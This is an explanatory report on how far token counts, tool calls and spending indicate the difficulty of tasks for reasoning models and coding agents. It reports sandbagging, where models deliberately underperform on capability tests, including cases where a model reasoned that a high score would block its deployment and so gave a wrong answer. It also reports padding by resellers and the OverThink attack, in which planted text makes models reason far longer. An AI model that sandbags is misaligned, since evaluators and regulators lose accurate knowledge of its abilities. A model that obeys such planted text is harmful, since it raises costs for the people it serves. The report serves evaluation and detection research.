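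*Predictive Auditing* estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. This reverses the inference from token count to difficulty and has a similar weakness, because the same question and answer can come from traces of very different lengths. Hoque and colleagues raised its estimates by 30% just by rewriting answers in a longer style, and by up to 247% when the auditor was trained on data from the seller. A third audit, which checks the reported counts for statistical irregularities, missed inflation of about 51% even when the user could read the whole trace.

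These experiments show that sellers could overcharge, but they don't show that any seller has. The closest thing to market evidence is *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studied visible output. It tested five ways a seller could lengthen the responses of four open-weight models. Each method made the average response more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on average. With the simplest method, a hidden instruction, accuracy rose slightly, and an AI judge rated 97% of the responses as natural.

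The audit by Chen and colleagues sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request that encourages a longer response. If the seller has already pushed the model to write at length, the request can't lengthen the response much, so an unusually small increase is suspicious. In controlled tests, the audit wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest set-ups on average. It flagged 7 of 15 third-party services that resell access to GPT models, though Chen and colleagues say this is not conclusive evidence of deliberate manipulation.

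Another reason for caution is that the flags may partly reflect which model a service offers. The audit cleared all four services that offered GPT-4o-mini, and all seven services it flagged offered GPT-5.4 or a later model. If flags were unrelated to the model, the audit would clear all four GPT-4o-mini services only about 5% of the time. Newer models may respond less to the request for length, and Chen and colleagues had set the audit's thresholds on older open-weight models. But the audit flagged three of the newer models at some sellers and not at others, which the choice of model alone doesn't explain.

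A correct bill doesn't rule out padding. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same scripted conversation through ten API resellers. For GPT-4o, eight charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied. Two charged more, one of them by 62.8%, an excess that came from the price rather than the token count. But one of the eight that billed correctly reported about 365,000 output tokens, compared with 201,000 from the official service. Padding could explain the difference, but so could the reseller serving a different model under the same name, and Lin and colleagues found signs of such substitution at several resellers.

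Honest mistakes also distort the figures. Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) attributes an estimated $1.7 million in overcharges to errors. According to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026), OpenAI made the opposite error in November 2026, undercounting most users' consumption during the launch week of its GPT-6.2 models. After the correction, users reached their limits 40% faster on one model and 25% faster on the other. Anyone who measured a task's difficulty by the share of a usage limit it consumed would have seen the same tasks suddenly appear harder.

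None of these audits checked a leading developer's own count of hidden reasoning tokens. The motive for inflating that count is well established, but there is no direct evidence that a leading developer has done so.

### Outsiders who slow a model down

Reasoning models often process text written by strangers, such as web pages and shared documents. An attacker who wants to raise a company's costs or slow its service can plant text there that makes the model reason for longer. *OverThink* (2025) measured increases in reasoning tokens of up to 12, 27 and 46 times on three question-answering benchmarks, and up to 12.7 times in initial tests with coding agents. The models still gave the expected answers, so a user would have little reason to suspect an attack. Filtering and automatically paraphrasing the incoming text were largely ineffective defences.

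These figures are maximums from an experiment, and they don't show how often such attacks happen. But an attack can change the token count far more than ordinary differences in difficulty do. In the earlier invented example, an attack with the largest measured effect would raise the typical easy task from 2,000 tokens to 92,000, while a typical hard task uses 6,300. The token count would then be almost useless for judging how hard the user's question was.

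### Employees whose token use is tracked

People can also pad token counts. Some companies treat the number of tokens an engineer uses with coding agents as a sign of productivity or enthusiasm for AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples, including a dashboard built by a Meta employee on which colleagues competed to be the top token user, and minimum monthly spending targets at Salesforce. An engineer can climb such a ranking by giving an agent pointless work. Meta has since told engineers that it won't use token counts to evaluate their impact, and Amazon has closed a leaderboard. Reports that employees inflated their usage remain anecdotal.

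Agarwal and colleagues tested whether token use measures output. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software development tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. The company's internal gateway recorded the tokens in every call to a coding agent, and its repositories recorded commits (saved sets of code changes). The researchers compared each engineer's weeks with one another to remove the effect of stable differences between people, such as role and working style.

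In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10% more commits, and in weeks when they made twice their usual number of commits, they used about 20% more tokens. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. The engineer's identity accounted for 79% of the variation in weekly tokens, though that figure comes from the same data used to fit the model. The engineer's output predicted much less, so engineers' habits seem to affect token use much as a model's trained habits do.

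Useful work could account for much of the gap between tokens and commits. In a separate company survey, technical staff reported in 89% of their evaluations that they had used coding agents for work other than coding, including data analysis, research and planning. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most about two fifths of the tokens did not vary with the week's commits. Some of these tokens probably went to work that never becomes a commit and some to failed attempts, but the token records don't show how many went to each.

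Engineers in the study chose how much to use the agents, so the results show only associations. Commits are also a rough measure of output, since one may be a one-line fix or a week's work. JetBrains builds AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been product testing. The study set no target for token use, so it measured the ordinary relation between tokens and output, not the effect of padding. But padding would be hard to notice, because token use already had a 39-fold range among weeks with similar output. If an engineer doubled their token use to climb a leaderboard, the increase would be small by comparison.

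### Whether surplus tokens do any work

Padding would be easier to recognise if tokens that looked unnecessary really did nothing. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this with the natural variation in a model's own reasoning. They had 25 models answer the same mathematics questions many times, and paired a shorter attempt with one at least 50% longer that followed the same plan. An AI judge decided whether two plans matched after a program had hidden the numbers, so that it could not match traces by their results. The measure was

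Δ = accuracy of longer traces − accuracy of shorter traces

For the 13 reasoning models in the main group, Δ was −0.5 percentage points on MATH-500, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. The result was nearly the same with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Length helped some other models, by about 2 points for a family distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and by almost 8 points for an older model, Mistral-7B, on grade-school problems.

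The pairing also helps to explain why long attempts fail more often. For Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across ordinary attempts, but almost none between attempts with the same plan. This supports the earlier explanation that confusion causes both the extra length and the error. Later reasoning can still cause some errors, as it did in the forced-answering experiments. Pairing by plan leaves out attempts in which the model used its extra tokens to switch to a different approach, which may be the most likely to lose a correct answer.

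The content of the extra tokens seems to matter more than their number. A labeller that did not know which answers were right classified the extra material in each longer trace. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace won than when it lost, but checking was more common in wins for the DeepSeek family and some of the other reasoning models. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that longer traces tend to contain more checking relative to the core solution, with a correlation of 0.53. Much of what looks like padding is therefore checking, which sometimes prevents a mistake.

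Wang and Reid gave six models a concise worked solution padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The models were about as accurate as with the concise solution alone, and 2 to 25 points less accurate than with a real explanation of similar length. This suggests that the meaningless text didn't help these models, although other experiments have found that such text can help.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) trained small models on artificial tasks and replaced the written reasoning with rows of dots. On the longest inputs, the models were right 66% of the time without dots, which was close to chance, and 100% of the time with them. A dot gives a reader no information, but the model still runs its whole network at that position and can store intermediate results in its activations for later positions to use.

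The effect also appears in much larger models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) placed filler between the question and the model's answer. On one type of addition problem, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. Scrambled filler gave a smaller gain. Filler placed before the question gave none, which is consistent with the model using the extra positions to work on a question it has already processed. Gains were smaller on a harder version, where 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%.

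Models can write useful filler themselves. When researchers told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler, it wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Wang and Reid's models already had a worked solution, which gave them both the steps and many positions at which to compute. The models in the filler experiments had no written reasoning, so the dots were their only extra positions. Filler therefore seems most useful when a model has little written reasoning, and a long trace that already contains proper reasoning may gain nothing from added filler.

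### Why the text alone cannot identify padding

Whether tokens are padding depends on why the model produced them, which the text usually doesn't show. A model may repeat a check because it is uncertain, because graders favored thoroughness, because a seller secretly instructed it to, or because it is trying to make a shortcut look like honest work.

The quality of the text is also an unreliable sign of padding, because a model can do useful computation while writing dots or bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models only on valid solutions to grade-school problems and then tested them on longer ones. Invalid traces accompanied 0.5% of the correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. Training on written solutions had nevertheless substantially improved accuracy on the 23-operation problems, so discarding every invalid trace as padding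 would probably discard some that helped. It is also easy to mistake padding for work, since copied blocks of sensible reasoning passed the *CoIn* audit although the model had done no extra work.

An investigator can test whether the answer depended on some of the tokens by removing or replacing them and rerunning the model. If it didn't, the tokens were unnecessary, but they could still come from overthinking. To show that they were padding, the investigator has to change the suspected reward while keeping the task the same, for example by retraining with a different grader, sending the question to another seller, deleting the inserted text or removing the leaderboard. If the extra tokens then disappear, the reward was probably causing them. Outsiders can switch sellers or delete suspicious text from a prompt, but only the developer can retrain the model.

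## Tool calls and tokens in agents that act over many steps

Most of the tokens an agent uses are text it has already processed, because the harness resends the whole history at every step. The total therefore depends heavily on how many steps the agent takes and how much text it collects early on, as well as on how much thought the task needs.

### Why tokens grow faster than steps

In a hypothetical run of five steps, an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and task text. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the history grows by 2,000. In two other versions of the run, the agent also opens a large irrelevant file, which adds 8,000 tokens.

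| Input tokens at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detour | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 | 70,000 |
| Irrelevant file opened at step 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 26,000 | 102,000 |
| Irrelevant file opened at step 4 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 | 16,000 | 26,000 | 78,000 |

Without the detour, the model reads 70,000 tokens and writes 2,500, so input makes up about 97% of the total. Opening the file at step 1 adds 32,000 tokens, because the model then reads it at each of the four later steps. The same mistake at step 4 adds only 8,000.

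Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, give the general rule. If the first part of a run lengthens the history by *g* tokens and *n* model calls follow, the later calls cost *n* × *g* tokens more than they would have with the original history. When every step adds *g* tokens to a starting input of *L*, the total input over *n* steps is

*nL* + *g* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

With the numbers above, the model reads 2.95 million tokens in a run of 50 steps, 42 times as many as in the run of five steps. Some harnesses shorten the history when it gets long, which slows this growth.

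Much of the text that the agent keeps rereading is useless to it. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked which lines of tool output agents later referred to in their messages, commands or reasoning. On average, agents used only 27% of the tokens the tools returned.

The cost in money grows differently, because providers store text they have already processed and charge much less to read it again. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, rereading 100,000 stored tokens costs as much as writing 1,000 new ones. But agents reread so much that rereading can still become the largest expense. In two sets of recorded sessions, the share of the cost spent on rereading rose with session length, from 13% to 53% in one and from 30% to 73% in the other. Each tool call also triggers another reading of the history, so among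 sessions of similar length, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

### How token use compares with expert ratings

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how well an agent's token use reflects difficulty for humans. They ran eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi-K2, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives the agent a real problem report from GitHub with the code it concerns, and tests check the fix. Every model attempted every task four times in the OpenHands harness, for a total of 16,000 runs. On average, a task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code, mainly because input accumulated.

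Experts had already estimated how long a professional developer would need for each task. Tasks with higher estimates tended to use more tokens, but the relation was weak (Kendall's tau of 0.32). Kendall's tau compares the number of task pairs that are in the same order on both measures with the number that are in opposite orders. If there were no ties, 0.32 would mean that 66% of pairs are in the same order and 34% are in opposite orders. Many tasks have the same estimate, so the share in the same order is probably somewhat higher than 66% among pairs with different estimates.

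The groups also overlapped. Some tasks rated under 15 minutes (6.7%) used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour, and some tasks rated over an hour (11.1%) used fewer than the average task rated under 15 minutes. Some of the mismatch may come from the ratings, which are estimates in broad bands. Still, these token counts are averages over repeated runs, and a single run would be a worse guide to a task's difficulty.

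The models also used different numbers of tokens on the same tasks. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues found that the models ranked much the same by token use on the 230 tasks that all eight solved as on the 100 that all eight failed. This suggests that the gap comes from the models' behavior. In some of the models that used more tokens, about half of the file views and edits were repeats on the same file.

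These differences in token use between models were larger on tasks they failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on tasks every model failed than on tasks every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. The differences between models therefore can't be corrected by scaling each model's token counts by a fixed factor, and a large total from Kimi-K2 is stronger evidence that the run is failing than of how long a person would need for the task.

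All these runs used one harness, OpenHands, so the ranking might change with another. OpenHands may also have inflated the totals. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, reports that OpenHands tends to read entire files where other harnesses search for the relevant lines.

### How much identical runs differ

Bai and colleagues report that when the same model attempted the same task four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average. In extreme cases, one run used up to 30 times as many tokens as another.

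Two other experiments found variation close to the average figure. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench tasks and repeated each set-up 15 times. A typical run differed from the average by a factor of about 1.34 (the geometric standard deviation, which is the standard deviation on a logarithmic scale converted back into a factor). In Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, the run with the most input tokens out of ten identical runs typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest.

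These results agree once the number of runs is taken into account, because the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive run grows with the number of runs. If the logarithm of cost is normally distributed with Smékal's spread, the most expensive of four runs typically costs 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten typically costs 2.5 times as much. This much variation would practically never produce a 30-fold gap. Gaps that large probably involve runs that got stuck or gave up early, or tasks on which agents are much less consistent.

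An evaluator can use the same spread to estimate roughly how many runs it takes to compare two tasks. If one task's average is twice the other's, about two runs of each are enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If the average is only 20% higher, the evaluator needs about 21 runs of each. Most evaluations run each task far fewer than 21 times.

### Costlier tasks and costlier runs

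Across the models that Bai and colleagues tested, tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates. They then ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell back among the runs that used more tokens.

The two patterns are compatible, just as they were for people solving the ARC puzzles. Suppose an agent succeeds on an easy task in 88% of the runs that use 1 million tokens and 90% of the runs that use 2 million. On a hard task, it succeeds in 30% of the runs that use 4 million tokens and 32% of the runs that use 8 million. Across all the runs, success falls from about 89% to about 31% as token use rises. But on each task, the runs that use more tokens are slightly more likely to succeed.

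On a single task, a run may be expensive because the agent tested its fix more thoroughly or because it followed a wrong lead. A run may be cheap because the agent found the problem at once or because it stopped too soon. These effects seem to roughly cancel out in the SWE-bench data, which would explain why accuracy changes so little after the second-cheapest run.

The agent's actions help to separate these cases. Agents returned to the same file to view or edit it much more often in the more expensive runs. Bai and colleagues interpret this as unproductive searching, though they note that not every expensive run fits that description. An agent may also have a good reason to reopen a file, such as checking an edit, so repetition justifies a closer look at the run but doesn't prove that it went wrong.

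### Whether agents can predict their own costs

Bai and colleagues found that models predict their own token use poorly. An accurate prediction might be a better sign of a task's difficulty than the final total, because it would leave out accidents during the run. The study let each model inspect the code and run existing tests, then estimate its token use without attempting a fix. The estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Estimates were usually worse for input tokens than for output tokens, and every model tended to guess too low.

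Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a task as on doing it, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on predicting as on doing. The best correlations relied on a worked example in the prompt. Without it, the correlations for the two models that still followed the instructions fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Models' estimates remain too optimistic after they start work. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed partial runs to five models and asked them after each step how much more they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This supports Bai and colleagues'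 suggestion that models use so many tokens on failed tasks because they don't recognise when to stop. Stopping at the first warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Other forecasting methods are also inaccurate before a run begins. Ouyang and colleagues trained a forecaster on records of earlier agent runs and compared it with several methods, including asking the model for an estimate. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench tasks, the trained forecaster's average error at the start was 144,000 tokens, only slightly better than the model's 152,000. When the forecaster could update after each step of the run, its average error for the remaining tokens was 80,000, against 126,000 for the model. Much of the token use therefore seems to depend on what happens during the run.

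A trial run on a new task is a better guide to its cost than an estimate based on other tasks. Smékal predicted the cost of an unfamiliar task from four others, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the cost of individual runs. After one low-effort run on the new task, which cost $0.11, the correlation rose to 0.72. Smékal tested this on only five tasks, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but the single run clearly added information that the other tasks did not provide.

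### The state of the code and the wording of the task

Two agents can use different numbers of tokens to make the same fix in programs that behave identically, because one program is easier to find things in. Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of code repositories to measure this. The two versions in each pair behaved the same but differed in how many problems a code-checking program found, such as duplicated logic or overly complicated methods. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version.

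On the cleaner code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The pass rate was almost the same, at 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the code-checking program they used to define cleanliness.

The average effect was small, but individual tasks varied widely. Excluding control tasks, the change in input tokens ranged from a 47% decrease to a 44% increase, and the agent used fewer tokens on the cleaner version in only 16 of 27 tasks. The cleaner version helped most when a change involved several parts of a program. In one repository, two methods several hundred lines long had become short lists of calls to named helpers, and the agent used 35% fewer input tokens because it could search for the right place to edit. In another,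 the clean-up had spread code around the relevant method without simplifying it, and token use rose by 8%.

File organization can have a similar effect. Park and colleagues gave agents the same questions about the same documents but changed the file names and folder structure. With descriptive names in a single folder, agents made 3 to 6 searches per run on average. With random names in a deep tree of folders, they made 7 to 16. A monitor who counted tool calls would think the questions were harder in the second case, although the questions and their answers were the same.

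The description of a task can affect cost more than the state of the code does. Smékal wrote several versions of the description for each of five tasks, from a full specification with examples to a short statement of what the user wanted. Costs were on average 29.7% higher with the short statement than with the full specification, though the agent solved about as many tasks with either. The increase was 13% on one task and 115% on another. With so few tasks, the average is uncertain (90% interval 5% to 59%).

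Smékal also tried a version that contained the finished fix and told the agent just to apply it. This version cost between 5% and 19% as much as the full specification. The required change to the code was the same, so most of the usual cost came from working out what to change and checking the change.

Instructions can also create work that the task doesn't need. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, asked models to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. Six open-weight models used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens with this instruction, but the success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% without it. Repeating the task description in the prompt had almost no effect on cost, so the increase came from what the instruction asked for rather than its length.

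Their records also show why tool calls and tokens can give different impressions of the same run. Runs in which the model worked out one alternative and then discarded it cost about 1.9 times as much as runs without this, but their median number of tool calls was only 8, compared with 7. Runs with the most unnecessary checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none, and their median was 15 tool calls, compared with 6. These comparisons are between runs that happened to differ, so they don't prove that the checking caused the whole increase. But they suggest that a count of tool calls will miss extra work that the model does entirely in its reasoning.

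### The effect of the harness

The harness determines how much text accompanies each step, which tools the agent has and how much of the history it keeps. Several researchers have held the model and tasks fixed and changed only the harness. They all found that success changed little, but they disagree about how much resource use changed.

| Comparison | Models | Cost of the most expensive harness relative to the cheapest | Difference in success |
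|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 5 | Up to 2.6 times | Small |
| Liu and Han | 7, with costs for 5 | 1.03 to 4 times, depending on the model | Usually no larger than between reruns |
| Weinberger and Hozez | 7 | 5 to 30 times per success | Small |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | About 40 times, in tokens per solved task | 0 to 8 points |

Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) is the best-controlled comparison because it also repeated runs without changing anything. It tested three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost 3.2 times as much in the first run and 4 times as much in the second, with no detectable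 gain in success.

The amount of text a harness sends explains only part of the difference. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses. It took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its history grew with each step.

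A harness feature can also help one model and hinder another. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with parts they could switch on and off. A tool for keeping a written plan raised both success and cost for weaker models, because those models kept working long enough to attempt a fix. For stronger models it lowered the cost, mainly by cutting redundant checks after an edit. Replacing specialised tools with a plain command line saved money for models that were good at writing commands, since they could combine several operations in one call. The number of tool calls therefore depends partly on how much a single call can do.

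The 40-fold difference in token use between harnesses reported in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) is probably too large. Vats and Golev compared three harnesses on 50 tasks, using each harness's own token totals. For Goose, the harness with the lowest total, this works out to only about 500 to 750 tokens per step. That seems too few to include the instructions and history the model has to receive at every step. The other two harnesses counted stored text in full, so much of the gap may reflect different ways of counting. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently, but argue that the ratio is robust because it relies only on totals.

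The difference that Weinberger and Hozez found between Claude Code and a much lighter harness, PI.DEV, may not be typical either. For the six open-weight models, Claude Code worked through a translation layer, which isn't how most people use it. It sent 12 to 15 times as much fixed text as PI.DEV and took 2 to 7 times as many turns. About half of its tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% in PI.DEV, so some of the extra cost came from tests that these tasks seldom needed.

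Billing discounts can produce a large difference in cost even when the agent does similar work. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), runs with Claude Opus cost about six times as much in the Codex harness as in Claude Code, while runs with a GPT model cost between 1.0 and 1.4 times as much. Over 90% of the tokens that Claude Code recorded for Claude models were stored text at the reduced price, while Codex recorded none. These costs are the harnesses' estimates, not actual bills, so part of the sixfold difference may be an accounting error.

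A harness can also change how much a model reasons without notifying the user. Weinberger and Hozez found that the set-up of DeepSeek Harness they tested set the model to reason intensively on every ordinary request. They ran Claude Sonnet 5 on five tasks, three times each, first with that default and then with a program that adjusted the effort setting. The average cost per run fell from $0.28 to $0.07, and the agent succeeded in all 15 runs both times. The same program saved only about 19% in Claude Code, where there was less unnecessary reasoning to remove.

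## Deliberate underperformance and what spending can reveal about it

When a model fails a test, an evaluator usually wants to know whether it could have passed. This matters most in tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking, because developers and governments may apply fewer safeguards to a model that scores low. A low score is misleading if the model sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. Token counts are an unreliable way to detect sandbagging. A model that isn't trying may use few tokens, but so may a model that tries and fails, and a sandbagging model may also write a long trace.

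### Four explanations for a failed run

A model may have failed because the task was too hard. Such failures tend to use many tokens, as on the ARC puzzles and HorizonMath, because the model keeps searching for a solution. But some models use fewer tokens on problems far beyond their ability.

The model may also have underthought the task, meaning that it stopped or changed approach before doing enough work, without any intent to fail. For example, the small model rushed the combined cookie and polynomial questions even though it could solve each one separately. An evaluator who knew only that the model had the ability, did little work and failed might suspect sandbagging, yet nothing in the experiment gave the model a reason to fail. Underthinking can also produce a long trace if the model tries many approaches and abandons each one too soon.

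A third possibility is that the budget was too small. This is the easiest explanation to check, because the run ends at the limit and the evaluator can repeat it with a higher one. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, trained a small model to score lower and measured a drop of 38 points on a coding benchmark with a limit of 16,384 tokens. As many as 14 of those points may have come from answers that the limit cut off. Doubling the limit from 8,192 tokens had not solved the problem, because the model often failed to stop writing.

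If a model is sandbagging, its token count depends on how it chooses to fail. It uses few tokens if it picks a wrong option without working on the problem, and about the usual number if it solves the problem and changes the answer at the end. Reasoning about whether to fail, or how to make a mistake look natural, adds tokens. A model that imitates a weaker one may use as many tokens as the weaker one would.

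### What deliberate failures look like

Researchers use "sandbagging" to mean two different things. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a discussion of research on AI "scheming", describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a right answer might provide dangerous information. In another, they told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The first model was following an instruction, but the second had to work out for itself that failing would serve its goal. It wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

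*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test of Mistral Large. The main instructions encouraged the model to do its best, but its input also included a developer's note warning that a high mathematics score would prevent its deployment. It solved only two thirds of 30 grade-school problems. The paper includes one failed trace, which is three sentences long and contains no arithmetic. In it, the model reasons that a correct answer might jeopardize its deployment and decides to give a wrong one.

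That trace fits the theory that sandbagging uses fewer tokens, but a model that states an intention to fail may still do the whole task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on coding tasks and then produced correct code. An explicit statement of intent is still much better evidence of sandbagging than a token count, but outsiders often can't look for one because developers hide or summarise the reasoning.

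Whether a model sandbags may also depend on what it believes about the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) gave a model harmless data-analysis questions but presented them as part of a test of its ability to falsify research. A model that doubted this story would have no reason to hold back, so the study trained it on synthetic documents that supported the story and checked whether it then underperformed. Such an experiment can show that a model is willing to sandbag, but not that it does so in any particular real evaluation.

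### How little a short trace proves

Suppose that 1% of a model's failures are sandbagged, and that traces are short in 60% of sandbagged failures and 20% of honest ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 10,000 failures, they give:

| | Short trace | Longer trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |

Of the 2,040 short traces, 60 come from sandbagging. A short trace therefore raises the probability of sandbagging from 1% to only about 3%, even though sandbagged failures are three times as likely to be short as honest ones. A longer trace lowers the probability to 0.5%. If the model matches the lengths of honest failures, only 20 of the 100 sandbagged traces are short, and the probability stays at 1% whatever the length.

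The result depends heavily on how common sandbagging is. If sandbagging caused 40% of failures, as it might in a test designed to provoke it, a short trace would raise the probability that a failure was deliberate to 67%. But an evaluator who already knew that 40% of failures were deliberate would have good reason to be suspicious even without the token counts.

Several failures together can provide stronger evidence. Suppose instead that a model either sandbags in all its failures or in none, that the prior probability of sandbagging is again 1%, and that six of its ten failures have short traces. Each short trace multiplies the odds of sandbagging by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each longer one by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The combined factor is

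3⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 46

which raises the probability to about 32%. This calculation treats honest failures as independent of one another, which they often aren't. A model with a trained habit of stopping early would produce many short failures for the same innocent reason, and the calculation would count that one habit as evidence six times over.

### Answers too fast to be real work

People who run tests for humans have a similar problem when the result doesn't matter to the test-taker. Some students click through the questions without trying, and their low scores then say little about their ability. In 2005, Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response time effort, which *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes as the share of questions on which someone takes adequate time. For person *j* on a test of *k* questions,

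RTE*ⱼ* = (number of answers at or above the time threshold) / *k*

If a student answers 6 of 40 questions faster than the threshold, the measure is 34/40, or 0.85. The threshold should be so low that nobody could read the question and work on it in that time. One later rule sets it at 10% of the average time on the question, up to a maximum of ten seconds. A question that takes a minute on average has a threshold of six seconds, and one that takes three minutes has a threshold of ten.

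The method works well for people partly because evaluators can check it. Rapid guesses are right about as often as random ones, which confirms that the students weren't solving the questions. Researchers can also ask students how hard they tried or look for unusual patterns of answers. According to *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing*, response times are popular because computers record them automatically and researchers can use them to identify individual guesses.

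An evaluator could apply the same rule to reasoning tokens, for example by flagging any trace shorter than 10% of the model's average on that question. But a model has no equivalent of the time a person needs to read, and it can answer competently after a very short trace. Qwen3-14B, for instance, answered MMLU-Pro questions competently without any reasoning. The human method is also too narrow for most tests of agents. Wise and Gao (2017) point out in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that it suits multiple-choice questions that the test-taker must answer before moving on. They extended it to skipped questions and careless written answers, but an agent that edits files for two hours doesn't produce a series of separately timed answers.

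A more basic problem is that response time effort detects people who don't care about the result, while a sandbagger does care and wants to fail. In people, not caring and trying to fail can have opposite effects on speed. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that people pretending to be impaired had slow reaction times, well outside the range of both healthy people and patients with real brain injuries. Their times also varied more from trial to trial. They were apparently imitating how they thought an impaired person would respond, but overdid it.

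There is a little direct evidence from language models on how sandbagging affects response length. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small models to fail grade-school mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned an audit, and used response length as one of the signals for detecting this. In one version, the sandbagged answers averaged 51 characters longer than the honest ones. The difference faded after retraining, and the full detector then did little better than chance. The study measured the length of visible answers, not reasoning traces, but the results suggest that length is an unstable signal and that evaluators can't assume sandbagged answers will be longer or shorter than honest ones.

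### Scores below chance

A second method from human testing uses the score rather than the time taken. Psychologists use symptom validity tests to find out whether someone is faking an impairment such as memory loss. Each question offers two options, so someone who has forgotten the answers will get about half right by guessing. Someone who scores well below half must know some of the right answers in order to avoid them.

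On a test with 50 two-choice questions, a person who guesses averages 25 right answers and gets 15 or fewer only about once in 300 attempts. Treating scores that low as a sign of faking therefore seldom flags honest people, but it misses many who fake. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) notes that a substantial share of people who fake an impairment deliberately answer at random and so score close to chance.

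*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried the method on three language models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was told to underperform deliberately and then answered 500 questions in each of four MMLU-Pro subjects. None of the 12 resulting scores was significantly below the 10% expected by chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

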